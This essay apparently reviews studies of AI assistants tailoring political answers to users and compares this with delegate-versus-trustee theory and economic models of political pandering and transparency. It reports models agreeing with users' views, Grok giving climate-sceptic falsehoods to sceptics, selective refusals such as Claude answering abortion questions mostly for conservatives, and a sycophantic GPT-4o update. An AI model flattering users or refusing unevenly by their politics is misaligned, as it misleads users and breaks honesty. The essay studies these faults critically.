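How a model learns about the user also matters. Fu and colleagues' results imply that the ranking of models by how much they tailor their answers could nearly reverse when users express opinions over several turns instead of giving a one-sentence label. The systems in Timoneda's study inferred users' politics from the conversation, since they placed users correctly on an ideological scale when asked. A failure to recognise the user therefore cannot explain why some of them gave everyone the same answer.

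Refusals can hide or exaggerate a difference. Suppose a system answers 20 of 100 conservatives and 20 of 100 liberals, and refuses everyone else. It tells all 20 conservatives that abortion should always be illegal, which is scored 0, and its answers to the liberals average 8. Researchers who drop the refusals will report a gap of 8 points, while those who score each refusal as a neutral 5 will get averages of 4.0 and 5.6, a gap of 1.6. Neither gap shows that 160 of the 200 users got no answer. Scoring refusals at 5 also obscured a change between two versions of Grok. Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 averaged 5.10 and 4.72 on abortion, although the newer version had stopped agreeing with liberals and still agreed with conservatives.

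Missing answers also make the remaining ones harder to trust. When Timoneda scored every refusal in the way that most weakened the pattern of tailoring, the pattern remained only for GPT on abortion, and for GPT and DeepSeek on Catalan independence, the other contested topic. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues excluded Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from their biography results because it gave usable answers to only 59 percent of the prompts, and it more often failed to answer when the user was conservative.

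The choice of questions probably explains a good deal too. Törnberg and Schimmel selected questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, and Fu and colleagues wrote items with evidence on both sides. The audience-tuning experiments also used ambiguous material. By contrast, the systems that kept their answers in Timoneda's conversations did so mainly on climate change and Nazism, where one answer is much easier to defend.

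### How far models resemble survey respondents

The explanation for interviewer effects that best fits language models is that the interviewer changes what comes to mind. A sentence about the asker changes which answers are probable, much as an interviewer's face may change which thoughts occur to a respondent. Explanations based on politeness or fear assume that the respondent is withholding a view, and nobody has shown that a model has a view on abortion to withhold. Training may also make models more likely to agree with the user, an effect with no close counterpart in survey interviews. Models can also get facts wrong for some askers, as Davis and Silver's respondents did. Grok called the warming mostly natural in about a quarter of its answers to climate sceptics. But these errors matched the user's view, so they look more like agreement than the loss of performance that stereotype threat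 describes.

The survey remedies carry over unevenly to language models. Leaving out the introduction resembles letting respondents fill in a survey themselves, but the models still inferred from the multiple-choice format that a researcher was asking. A list experiment would probably achieve little, since it works by hiding an answer the respondent already has and doesn't want to reveal.

Varying the asker works better with models than with people. A person interviewed first by a black interviewer and then by a white one would remember the first interview, so a survey firm has to compare different people. In a paired audit, researchers put the same question to the same model in separate conversations, changing only the user. They can report which users get which answers, but they cannot tell which answer is the model's own.

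## Delegates and trustees: when following an audience is a fault

A paired audit can show that an assistant gives the shop owner and the shop worker different answers, but not whether that is wrong. Political theorists have argued for centuries over a similar question, whether a representative such as the town councillor should vote for something her voters want but she thinks is a mistake. A delegate follows constituents' expressed wishes, while a trustee follows his or her own judgement of what is good for them.

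### Burke at Bristol

The classic defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given on 3 November 1774, just after the city elected him to Parliament. Bristol's other new member had told voters that his will ought to be subservient to theirs, and seemed to favour letting them issue binding instructions. Burke disagreed. He thought a representative should keep in close touch with constituents, give their wishes great weight and always put their interest before his own, but should not give up his judgement to their opinion.

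Burke granted that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. But he considered it a matter of reason, and saw no sense in deciding before the discussion, or in leaving the decision to people 300 miles from the debate. He also argued that Parliament was the assembly of one nation, not "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests", so a member for Bristol should oppose Bristol when it wanted something plainly against the good of everyone else. The two arguments are separate, because a member could use his own judgement and still serve only Bristol.

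Burke's independence lost him his seat in Bristol. According to an editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he had caused so much discontent by 1780 that he could not win there again. He withdrew and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, an alternative few representatives have.

Supporters of instructions reply that voters fully understand the work they send a representative to do, could have done it themselves, and have to live with the results. If he may overrule them whenever he thinks he knows better, their vote gives them very little control. Burke's answer depended partly on a belief that few people would now defend. As the political theorist Hanna Pitkin explains in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Burke thought that the mass of people could not govern themselves and needed a "natural aristocracy" to do it. He also held that Birmingham,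 which elected no members, could still have "virtual" representation in Parliament.

### Between the two extremes

Pitkin thought both sides were partly right. A representative who only passes on instructions is not really acting, and one who ignores her constituents is not acting for them. *Modes of Political Representation* (Andeweg and Thomassen, 2005) quotes Pitkin's statement that the represented "must be both present and not present". A representative can therefore disagree with her constituents, but not seriously and all the time.

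A representative can't solve the problem by imitating the person she represents, either. Pitkin imagines attending a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with figures. Jones would look at the numbers in horror and probably decide badly, but his representative has no duty to do the same. She can do what Jones wants or what is good for him, and Pitkin's theory relies on his objective interests to judge whether she has overstepped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* objects that Pitkin never adequately explains how to identify such interests. This gap is serious because anyone who wants to overrule Jones can claim to know his interests.

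In 2009, Andrew Rehfeld argued that the contrast between delegates and trustees combines three separate questions: whose good the representative pursues, whose judgement she relies on, and how much the threat of losing office affects her. If each question has two possible answers, there are eight kinds of representative. The councillor might, for example, use her own judgement to benefit only shop workers, or ask shop workers what would be best for the whole town.

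Rehfeld's last question also helps to distinguish a principled delegate from a councillor who only wants to keep her seat. The principled delegate thinks that voters have the right to decide, and would follow them even in her final term. But even with good motives, she is pandering if she votes for the rise at shop workers' request despite confidential figures showing that it would put most of them out of work. Economists have worked out formally when this leaves the public worse off. If she is free to share the figures, the obvious remedy is to show them to voters and ask again.

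Jane Mansbridge widened the debate in 2003 by describing four forms of representation. In promissory representation, a representative keeps the promises she made at the last election. In anticipatory representation, she does what she expects voters to approve of at the next one. In gyroscopic representation, she follows her own convictions, and voters choose her because of them. In surrogate representation, she represents people outside her own district.

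Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, argues that a gyroscopic representative is not simply a Burkean trustee. A trustee supposedly knows better than the people she serves, while a gyroscopic representative may be very like them. Voters can leave her alone if she already wants what they want and they have good information about her reasons. Mansbridge thinks choosing such a person is then more efficient than constantly monitoring her, and that tight control can weaken a person's own motivation to do good work.

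### What voters want

Martini and Marzi (2026), in *Citizens' Preferences for Representation Styles*, found voters evenly divided between delegates and trustees, although researchers have often assumed that voters want delegates. They used a January 2025 survey that asked roughly 15,000 people in eight European countries what members of parliament should do when they disagree with their own party's voters, on a scale from 0 (follow the voters) to 10 (follow their own judgement). Forty-two percent leaned toward the voters, 43 percent toward the member's own judgement, and 15 percent chose the midpoint. Support for delegates was highest in Belgium, at 52 percent, and support for trustees was highest in Britain, at 56 percent.

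The British figure is surprising because earlier research had found a preference for delegates there. The difference may come from the wording of the questions. Some earlier surveys asked about voters in general, and people may like a member less if he or she takes orders from one party's supporters.

Satisfaction with democracy was the best predictor of people's answers. The most satisfied respondents scored about one point closer to the trustee end than the least satisfied, after the researchers accounted for other differences, though this link was weak or absent in Hungary, Norway and Britain. Supporters of populist parties scored 0.6 points closer to the delegate end than supporters of mainstream parties. Supporters of governing and opposition parties did not differ reliably. These results suggest that people give representatives more freedom when they think the system works, although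 the survey cannot show which attitude came first.

Politicians tend to see their job differently than voters do. Andeweg and Thomassen report that between 76 and 85 percent of Dutch voters thought it more important for politicians to translate citizens' views into policy than to seek support for their own party's views. Only 33 percent of Dutch members of parliament agreed. *As you wish?* (2025) found that even the members most likely to be delegates were "staunch trustees". But when interviewers asked Dutch members in 2001 whether to follow their party's voters or their own opinion, 40 percent said it depended, and one called it "a silly question".

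### Who gives an assistant its instructions

A user who asks an assistant for a 200-word summary has given it an instruction. If she says that she owns a shop, thinks the minimum-wage rise is a mistake and wants to know what the assistant thinks, she has stated an opinion and asked a question. Burke made the same distinction when he promised to listen to his constituents' opinions but refused to treat them as orders. People who reject Burke's view of representation can accept it too. A delegate may have to vote as her constituents wish, but she can still tell them she thinks they are wrong, so the case for delegates is a poor defence of sycophancy.

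The comparison works better when an assistant acts for the user, for instance by sending emails or buying things. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025) argue in *From Delegates to Trustees* that designers increasingly need to face the old dilemma between delegate and trustee as AI systems make decisions or recommendations for people. But decisions and recommendations raise different problems. When Burke voted against Bristol's wishes, Bristol lost its say on that vote, whereas a user can ignore advice she dislikes. She therefore loses much less control when an assistant uses its own judgment in advising her than when it does so in spending her money.

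It is also unclear who an assistant's constituents are. The councillor's voters tell her what they want, live with the results and can remove her. With an assistant, these roles belong to different groups. The user makes the request and can switch to another product. Raters judged earlier answers, probably without knowing anything about this user. The developer sets the rules and can retrain the model. The public lives with the combined effect of millions of answers and, like Birmingham in Burke's time, has no vote. Each of Rehfeld's questions can therefore have a different group as its answer, since the same assistant might serve the user's good, reflect the raters' judgement and change only when the developer decides.

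Users could in principle choose an assistant for its known character, as Mansbridge's voters choose a gyroscopic representative. But Mansbridge's model requires good information about what the agent will do, and a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec is not always a reliable guide, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

### What the raters are there to do

Whether developers can claim that raters speak for the public depends on why the ratings count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known kind of preference-based training.) On the extension model, raters apply the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to consider, and the developer can overrule them at any time. On the evidence model, they provide information that the developer lacks, about facts or about what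 a community thinks. On the authority model, their choices count because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", which must be a random or representative group of the public and have the developer's consent.

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT is a clear example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters using a soft cut-off of 75 percent agreement with their own judgements. Anthropic's researchers that year mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement, so Coyne classes their approach as evidence. Jury learning is an example of authority. The person running the system decides which groups of raters should determine its output, and in what proportions.

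On the extension model, raters are the developer's delegates. On the authority model, they are more like voters, although a developer still has to choose to obey them. They don't represent the particular user asking a question in either role. If a representative panel spoke for the public, the natural result would be one policy for everybody, which might include refusing some questions. Such a policy would not by itself permit an assistant to match each user's politics.

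Coyne warns that a developer may advertise one model of representation while using another. For example, it might remove the raters who disagree with it, then say that the public decided how its assistant should behave. The raters would then appear responsible for harmful answers, although the developer had kept control. A politician does something similar when she claims to follow her constituents but has chosen which of them to listen to.

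Coyne leaves open whether such confusion contributes to sycophancy, but it plausibly could. If a developer simply asks raters which answer they prefer, they can honestly choose the one that agrees with them. The developer makes a mistake if they treat that choice as evidence of accuracy. Coyne recommends separating these judgements, with different raters and instructions for questions of fact, style and political controversy.

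### Three requests from the shop owner

If the shop owner asks an assistant to write a speech against the minimum-wage rise for a council meeting, the assistant should act much like a delegate. Burke objected to having to argue against his own convictions, but he would have been speaking in his own name, whereas the owner will give this speech in hers. A one-sided speech doesn't mislead her about what the assistant would otherwise say, because she asked for one side. The assistant still shouldn't invent figures, because they could deceive the other people at the meeting. It would also help her if the assistant privately mentioned the best argument she is likely to face.

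If she asks for the assistant's own view of the rise, agreeing with her defeats the purpose of the question. Hearing her own opinion repeated could make her more confident without giving her any better reason to be, and she might then spend money or campaign because of it. The argument for independence is strong here because she has asked for a second judgement and remains free to reject it.

But there are good reasons to distrust an independent assistant too. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned toward Democrats when they knew nothing about the user, and a model that didn't adjust to its users would give everyone answers with that lean. Burke was one member of a large assembly, had to defend his opinions against other members and could lose his seat in Bristol. An assistant gives its opinion in private, with no opponent present, to enormous numbers of people who never elected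 it or its developer. The owner also knows her own payroll and what she is willing to give up. If she distrusts the developer, she has much the same reason to want a responsive assistant as a dissatisfied citizen has to want a delegate.

These arguments justify working from her priorities, and perhaps keeping the assistant's opinion out of the conversation, but not pretending to agree. The assistant could ask whether she cares most about keeping her staff, their pay or the shop's survival, and then explain what the evidence implies for each. If it declines to give her its view, it should also decline when the shop worker asks. Claude did not meet this standard in Timoneda's conversations about abortion, since it answered almost only strong conservatives.

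Finally, suppose she asks who won the 2020 US presidential election. Joe Biden did, and her views don't change that answer under any theory of representation. Coyne assigns this example to the authority model, arguing that whether an assistant should answer or refuse is a question of democratic legitimacy. That is reasonable for political endorsements, which a representative panel might well decide to rule out, but much less persuasive for an election result. A refusal would suggest that the result is in doubt, and a panel with enough supporters of the losing side could vote for a refusal. The question of who won an election belongs under the evidence model, where Coyne places questions about medication doses.

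The assistant can still respond to her doubts. If she believes voting machines in a particular county changed the result, it can explain what the recount there found. Someone who only wanted to know who won wouldn't need that explanation.

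## Why an official chooses a popular policy believed to be wrong

If the councillor backs the minimum-wage rise despite her confidential figures on job losses, she harms the people she is trying to please. Voters can't easily prevent this by removing officials who do it, because they can't see the figures and may have to vote before the jobs disappear.

The political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled this problem in 2001. Under their definition, which Snyder (2011) quotes, an official who gives voters the policy they want is pandering only if she knows a different policy is better for them, so an official who shares the voters' mistake is not pandering.

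Snyder's example is Earl Warren, the governor of California, who faced re-election in 1950 while fear of communism was high. Warren proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear they were not Communists, seven months after denouncing a similar oath for university staff. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

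### What voters can infer from a choice

In the 2001 model, incumbents differ in competence, meaning how good their information is, and voters want to keep the competent ones. Events happen in this order:

1. Voters begin with the view that one policy, A, is probably better than the alternative, B.
2. The incumbent receives private information about which is better.
3. She chooses a policy, and voters see her choice.
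4. Voters may or may not learn whether the policy was right before the election.
5. They re-elect her if she seems more likely to be competent than her challenger.

She can't escape the problem by announcing that she has good evidence for B, since an incompetent incumbent could announce the same thing.

Suppose policy A is right with probability 60 percent. Half of incumbents are competent and know the truth. The other half get a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Voters re-elect an incumbent if they think she is more likely than not to be competent.

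If every incumbent acts on her information, the competent ones choose A 60 percent of the time. The less competent choose it 54 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), because their signals sometimes mislead them. Voters who see only the choice can then work out how likely the incumbent is to be competent:

after A: 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.54) = 0.53

after B: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.46) = 0.47

So voters re-elect her if she chose A and replace her if she chose B. If they also learn the result, they re-elect an incumbent who was right, because her chance of being competent is now 0.59. They replace one who was wrong, because a competent incumbent is never wrong. In later work that Snyder describes, Ashworth and Shotts call this an "asymmetric burden of proof". An incumbent who makes the popular choice keeps her job unless voters learn that she was wrong, while one who makes the unpopular choice loses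 it unless they learn that she was right.

Now take a less competent incumbent whose signal says B. Given that signal, B is right with probability 0.61. If q is the probability that voters learn the result in time, her chances of re-election are:

choosing A: (1 − q) + 0.39q

choosing B: 0.61q

She gains by choosing A unless q is above about 0.82. A competent incumbent who knows that B is right wins with probability 1 − q if she chooses A and q if she chooses B, so her threshold is 0.5. Even an official who is certain that the popular policy is wrong improves her chances by choosing it if the probability that voters learn the result is below one half. These thresholds assume that she cares only about re-election. They are lower if she also cares about getting the policy right.

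This calculation tests whether one incumbent would gain by acting insincerely while voters still expect everyone to be sincere. In a full equilibrium, voters' beliefs must match what incumbents do. As more of the less competent incumbents switch to A, choosing A becomes weaker evidence of competence. Once about 13 percent of those whose signal says B have switched, voters' estimate of the incumbent's competence is exactly 0.5 after either choice. The example has an equilibrium at that point whenever q is below 0.82. In it, voters are somewhat more likely to re-elect incumbents who chose A, and all the competent incumbents act on what they know. Only about 3 percent of all incumbents pander in this equilibrium, so many officials may be tempted to pander even if few do.

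This can happen even when voters reason well. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2023) describes a wider class of cases in which fully rational but imperfectly informed citizens reward bad actions, so that making an official more accountable makes her behave worse. The voters in the example draw the correct inference from what they see, but they see the official's choice more reliably than its result. This is also why watching officials more closely does not always help. A rater who scores an assistant's answer before anyone has checked it is in a similar position to these voters.

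### When defying opinion pays

An incumbent who is well ahead or well behind has much less reason to pander. If the challenger is weak, voters might re-elect anyone whose chance of being competent is above 0.4. Either choice then meets their standard, and the incumbent can lose her job only if her choice is proved wrong. If her signal favors B, she should choose B, because it is less likely to turn out wrong. If the challenger is strong and voters require 0.55, neither choice meets the standard unless it is proved right, and B again gives her the better chance. In the example, she has an incentive to pander only when the voters' standard lies between 0.47 and 0.53.

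The time left before an election affects q. Shotts says in *Political Machinations* (Chipman 2016) that newly elected leaders have an electoral incentive not to pander, since voters have time to see that an unpopular policy worked. That incentive weakens as the election approaches. On free trade, for example, Shotts says politicians move toward public opinion during election seasons, even though they probably know more than most voters about the economic case for it.

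But defying the public isn't always a sign of leadership. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts also found that an executive sometimes has an electoral incentive to choose a policy that is both unpopular and contrary to voters' interests. The example can produce this too. Suppose an incumbent is behind and will be reelected only if voters learn she chose correctly. Her signal favors A, which gives A a 0.78 probability of being right. If voters will certainly learn the result of B before the election but have only a 20 percent chance of learning the result of A, then choosing A gets her reelected about 16 percent of the time and choosing B about 22 percent, so she does better with B even though it is probably wrong.

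### Politicians and judges

Voters may doubt an official's aims as well as her competence. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole (2004) assume that every official knows which policy is best for the public. "Congruent" officials want that policy and the rest want the opposite one, but voters can't tell which kind they have. Officials also value staying in office. The model compares a "politician", who faces an election after the first of two decisions, with a "judge", meaning any official voters can't remove.

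If the politician values her job more than getting her way on the first decision, and voters won't learn the result before the election, she chooses the popular policy whatever her aims. After the election she has nothing left to run for, so she does what she prefers. A judge does what she prefers both times. Suppose the popular policy is right with probability 0.6 and 70 percent of officials are congruent. The formulas in the paper then give these averages:

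| Who decides | Right decisions out of two |
|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 1.20 |
| A judge | 1.40 |
| A politician who mainly wants to stay in office, if voters won't learn the result in time | 1.30 |
| A politician who mainly cares about the decision, if voters won't learn the result in time | 1.44 |
| A politician who mainly wants to stay in office, if voters are likely enough to learn the result in time | 1.70 |

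The pandering politician always performs somewhere between the referendum and the judge, because she follows public opinion in her first decision and acts like a judge in her second. So at least one of them does as well as she does or better. The politician who cares more about the decision than her job doesn't pander, and she slightly outperforms the judge because the election lets voters remove some officials with bad aims.

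The last row shows how much the speed of results matters. If a politician values keeping her job twice as much as getting her way now, she makes the right first decision, even if her own aims are bad, as long as voters have a better than even chance of learning the result. Maskin and Tirole call this "forward-looking pandering" because she is choosing what voters will favor once they know the outcome. It doesn't fit the definition of pandering used by Canes-Wrone and her colleagues, because the policy is in the public's interest.

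Officials must also decide whether to find out which policy is best. Information changes a judge's decision only when the popular policy turns out to be wrong for her purposes. In this example, that happens at most 60 percent of the time, and only 40 percent of the time for a congruent judge. A congruent politician has even less reason to gather information, because she could lose her job by acting on an unpopular finding. She may prefer to pay for polls. Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials should make technical decisions, especially those with slow results, and decisions in which the majority's wishes would probably seriously harm a minority. They also think unelected officials should have narrower discretion than elected ones.

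The case for judges depends on how they are chosen. The model draws judges and politicians at random from the same pool, but whoever appoints a real judge may choose someone with particular aims. If only half of officials were congruent, a judge would decide correctly half the time on average, and the public would do better by deciding for itself.

Maskin and Tirole cite evidence that elections change officials' behaviour. Besley and Payne found that people file more employment-discrimination charges in American states where judges face re-election, and Besley and Coate found lower electricity prices in states that elect their regulators. But neither result shows that the elected officials made worse decisions. Lower prices might mean that regulators are neglecting future investment to please customers, or bargaining harder on their behalf.

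### Why a candidate would admit to an unpopular view

*Informative Cheap Talk in Elections* (Kartik and Van Weelden, 2017) offers an explanation for why some candidates don't claim to agree with voters, even if voters reward agreement. When voters expect candidates to pander in office, "a known devil may be better than an unknown angel". Voters may prefer a candidate whose disagreeable views they already know, because that candidate has no reputation for agreement to protect.

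Suppose a minimum-wage rise would be right in 50 out of 100 years. One council candidate openly sides with shop owners and will back a rise only when the case is overwhelming, which happens in 30 of those 50 years, so he is wrong in the other 20. His rival may or may not secretly side with the owners, but she is so anxious not to look like their friend that she backs a rise every year. She is wrong in 50 years, even if she privately wants what the voters want.

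In this model, a little concern for reputation is good for voters. It pushes a secret ally of the owners to accept rises he would otherwise have blocked, and a candidate who shares the voters' aims makes mistakes only in borderline cases. Strong concern makes both ignore the evidence, and admitting to siding with the owners then becomes attractive. A candidate who admits this has in effect promised not to pander, and voters can believe him because he has given up the reputation that pandering would protect.

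In this equilibrium, candidates who share the voters' aims always say so, while those who don't sometimes admit it and sometimes pretend. When one candidate claims to agree with voters and the other admits to disagreeing, the one who admits it wins more than half the time. Without that better chance of winning, nobody would admit to disagreeing, because a pretender who wins has a better reputation in office.

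These admissions don't always help voters. Suppose voters initially think a candidate probably doesn't share their aims. If she says she does, they may become just uncertain enough that she panders more than if she had said nothing. Informative campaigns help more when voters begin with moderate confidence in the candidates.

Kartik and Van Weelden mention Richard Nixon, whose known anti-communism let him go to China with less fear of looking soft, and John McCain, who called his campaign bus the "Straight Talk Express". Russ Feingold, a very liberal senator, was the only Democrat to vote against dismissing the impeachment case against Bill Clinton. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, since voters may simply admire frankness. Callander, whose work Chipman describes, makes a different but related argument. When most candidates will say anything, an unpopular statement can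 persuade voters that the speaker is sincere.

### What presidents have done

While running for re-election in 1980, Jimmy Carter proposed cutting humanitarian aid, which he had previously wanted to expand. The first President Bush opposed extending unemployment benefits during the recession of the early 1990s, then supported it once the election campaign intensified. In Princeton Weekly Bulletin's *Q&A* (2006), Canes-Wrone says she tried to rule out other reasons for these reversals, such as changes in the policies or in conditions at home and abroad.

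In *The Conditional Nature of Presidential Responsiveness to Public Opinion*, Canes-Wrone and Shotts (2004) compared 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999 with polls asking whether the public wanted more or less spending on the same issues. According to Newswise, presidents and the public agreed only 51 percent of the time. Agreement was above 90 percent on health, crime and Social Security, but 32 percent on defence spending and foreign aid. Presidents seem to follow public opinion more closely on issues people encounter in their daily lives.

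The effect of approval ratings depended on the election. When it was distant, a president's approval had no relation to whether he took the popular side. When it was near, three things happened:

- Among presidents with approval below 50 percent, the more popular ones were more likely to take the popular side.
- Among presidents with approval of 60 percent or more, the more popular ones were less likely to do so.
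- Presidents of average popularity followed opinion most.

As the model predicts, very popular and very unpopular presidents follow public opinion less than others, since only an incumbent in a close race gains by pandering. Respect for voters alone would not obviously explain this pattern. A later note corrected the paper's comparative statics (its calculations of how responsiveness changes with conditions such as approval), so evidence of the pattern elsewhere would be useful.

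Rogowski (2023), in *Public Opinion and Presidents' Unilateral Policy Agendas*, did not find this pattern in executive orders, which presidents issue without a vote in Congress. Between 1954 and 2018, presidents issued more orders on issues that the public had come to see as important, especially familiar ones, but neither the electoral calendar nor the president's popularity made a significant difference. This weakens the case for a general rule about presidents. It doesn't directly contradict the budget study, because Rogowski's main analysis measured which issues presidents acted on, and a president can respond to public concern about crime with an order that most people dislike.

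Canes-Wrone thinks fears of pandering are overblown. In her research, electoral conditions mattered more than differences between individual presidents. Second-term presidents generally had little reason to pander, but Nixon, Reagan and Clinton were exceptions early in their second terms, when each faced a scandal or the threat of impeachment and tended to behave as if he were running again. This finding rests on very few cases, but it suggests that officials can pander to keep any kind of support, not only votes.

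### When the voters are right

None of these studies measured what a president privately believed about a policy. They show that presidents followed public opinion more when the theory predicts pandering, but a president who moves toward the public before an election might have decided that the public was right. Warren's case is better documented, though a politician writing years later has reasons to remember believing at the time that the policy was wrong.

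Even when an official acts against her own judgement, that judgement may be wrong. The less competent incumbent whose signal points to B is mistaken 39 percent of the time, and in those cases pandering gives voters the right policy. If the public's first view had been right with probability 0.75 instead of 0.6, the same signal would leave B with only a 44 percent chance of being right. She should then choose A on the evidence, which wouldn't be pandering. Kartik, Squintani and Tinn show that politicians may instead "anti-pander" by overreacting to their own information, and that some degree of pandering would then benefit society.

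In Maskin and Tirole's model, an official with bad aims, whom they call "non-congruent", always chooses the wrong policy when left alone. If she follows public opinion, she chooses the right one 60 percent of the time. Voters who strongly distrust their officials therefore have good reason to want them to pander.

Free trade shows how hard it can be to say who is right. Shotts treats politicians who turn against it before elections as giving in to a popular mistake. Voters may be mistaken about the country's total income, but an economist's forecast of that income does not show that a worker whose factory would close has misjudged her own interest. She could accept that the country would gain and still oppose free trade because she would lose her job.

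An accusation of pandering is therefore about what the official believed. Claiming that the policy did harm requires separate evidence that she was probably right. The councillor's case is unusually clear because her figures concern the jobs of the same workers who want the rise. But the figures could be wrong, and nobody outside the council can check them while they remain confidential.

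## How being watched can increase pandering

Publishing the councillor's figures would let outsiders check them, but showing voters more of an official's work can also encourage pandering. In the earlier example, the incumbent was tempted to pander because voters could see which policy she chose. She would not have been tempted if they could see only whether the policy worked.

Take the less competent incumbent whose information gave the unpopular policy, B, a 61 percent chance of being right. Suppose voters never see which policy she picks but sometimes learn whether it succeeded. If they learn nothing, her choice can't affect her re-election. If they learn the result, B gives her the better chance of keeping her job. She should therefore choose B however small the chance that voters learn the result, not only when that chance is above about 82 percent.

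In that example, so few incumbents pandered that voters lost fewer than one right decision in a hundred, but the loss can be much larger in other cases.

### Seeing the choice and seeing the result

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes information about an agent's actions from information about their results. The paper's main example could describe a fund manager who can bet on a share rising or falling, when both are equally likely. Half of managers are good, meaning they always recognise a coming rise but can only guess when the share is about to fall. Bad managers guess in both cases.

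If investors see only whether the bet paid off, a win raises their estimate that the manager is good from 50 to 60 percent, and a loss lowers it to 40. The manager does best by making whichever bet is more likely to win, and wins 62.5 percent of the time on average.

Now suppose investors can also see the bet. If they expect managers to bet honestly, they will estimate the chance that a manager is good as follows:

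| Bet | Share rises | Share falls |
|---|---|---|
| On a rise | 67% | 50% |
| On a fall | 0% | 50% |

Betting on a rise is never worse for the manager's reputation than betting on a fall, and it may be much better. A manager who sees signs of a fall will therefore bet on a rise, even though those signs are right two thirds of the time. Managers then all make the same bet whatever they see, so they win only half the time, and investors can no longer tell good managers from bad ones.

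This happens because skill shows up almost entirely in spotting rises. For a share that is equally likely to rise or fall, Prat's condition for honest betting to survive is:

good managers' edge in spotting falls / their edge in spotting rises ≥ how often managers wrongly expect a rise / how often they rightly expect one

The edge is the difference between good and bad managers' success rates. In the example, good managers have no edge in spotting falls, so the condition fails. If they recognised 75 percent of falls, their edge would be 25 points for falls and 50 for rises, and managers overall would expect a rise before 37.5 percent of falls and 75 percent of rises. The ratio of falls to rises would be one half for both the edges and the expectations, which just meets the condition. Showing investors the bets would then help them judge the managers without doing harm.

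Investors who would benefit from secrecy also have to commit to it in advance, because once the manager has invested, the investors can always learn something by looking. Prat cites a finding by Lakonishok and colleagues that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professionals monitor pension funds closely and mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. This fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

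Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that judging people by results may also hurt the public when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a river will flood a town. She should probably evacuate it, even though the evacuation will most likely prove unnecessary. If voters judge her only by whether she was right, she has a reason not to evacuate.

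### Seeming competent and seeming to have the right values

Officials depend on experts, who also have reputations to protect. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model an expert who cares only about being thought well informed. The expert reports private evidence to a listener, who later learns the truth and uses it to judge how well informed the expert was.

Suppose the expert's evidence is right 70 percent of the time, and the councillor already thinks it 80 percent likely that a minimum-wage rise would cost no jobs. If the evidence points to job losses, the chance that the rise is harmless is still 63 percent. The expert therefore calls it harmless, because that answer is more likely to be right. The councillor can work out that he would have said this whatever his evidence showed, so she learns nothing from him. Yet his evidence raises the risk of job losses from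 20 percent to 37 percent, which might have changed her vote. In this simple version, the expert can be honest only if the listener's initial confidence is no greater than the accuracy of his evidence.

Forecasts on a continuous scale are even harder to report honestly. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that experts will almost never reveal exactly what they know. In their main examples, experts want to move their reports toward what the listener already expected, because an extreme forecast looks like it came from bad information. A listener who understands this will not be misled on average but will get less detail. In one case, the listener can learn only whether the expert's figure is above or below the expected one. Experts who know how good they are may exaggerate instead. But Hörner and Onuchic (2026) find in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* that an expert can remain truthful when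 the listener has to choose between two rival speakers.

An adviser may also worry about seeming to have the wrong values. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, a policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other subjects. Even if she cares only about good policy, she may recommend affirmative action so that the policy maker will listen to her next time.

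Being right helps much less with this kind of reputation. Suppose the councillor thinks there is an 80 percent chance that her adviser is impartial and a 20 percent chance that he secretly sides with the shop owners and always advises against a rise. A rise is equally likely to be good or bad for the town, and the adviser's evidence is right 75 percent of the time. If the councillor expects an impartial adviser to be honest, Morris's formulas give these estimates of the chance that he is impartial:

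- If he supports the rise, 100 percent, whether or not he was right.
- If he opposes it and proves right, 75 percent.
- If he opposes it and proves wrong, 50 percent.

Opposing the rise damages an impartial adviser's reputation even when he is right. If later decisions matter enough to him, he will support the rise whatever his evidence shows. Supporting it then no longer proves that he is impartial, and an adviser who sides with the owners has reason to support it too. The councillor learns nothing from either adviser. The damage is limited, because Morris shows that advice is certain to become worthless only when the current decision matters little compared with later ones.

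Similarly, if voters suspect that the councillor favours the owners, she might vote in public for a rise that she would have rejected in a closed meeting.

Prat's fund manager bets honestly if investors see only the results. The councillor can't judge Morris's adviser by results alone, because she has to hear his advice, and learning the result afterwards does not fully restore his reputation. Maskin and Tirole found that quick results could make even officials with bad aims behave well, but their officials know for certain which policy is best. A bad result therefore reveals bad aims, whereas Morris's adviser may have been unlucky. Morris notes that honest advice could also survive if the adviser could later prove what evidence he had seen. Publishing the evidence may therefore do more good than publishing the vote when people suspect an official of bias.

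### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Some of the best evidence on these effects comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its 19 members are seven governors in Washington and 12 presidents of regional banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that only the minutes were kept. In October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had also kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and later agreed to publish new ones, each after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said after they learned of the transcripts.

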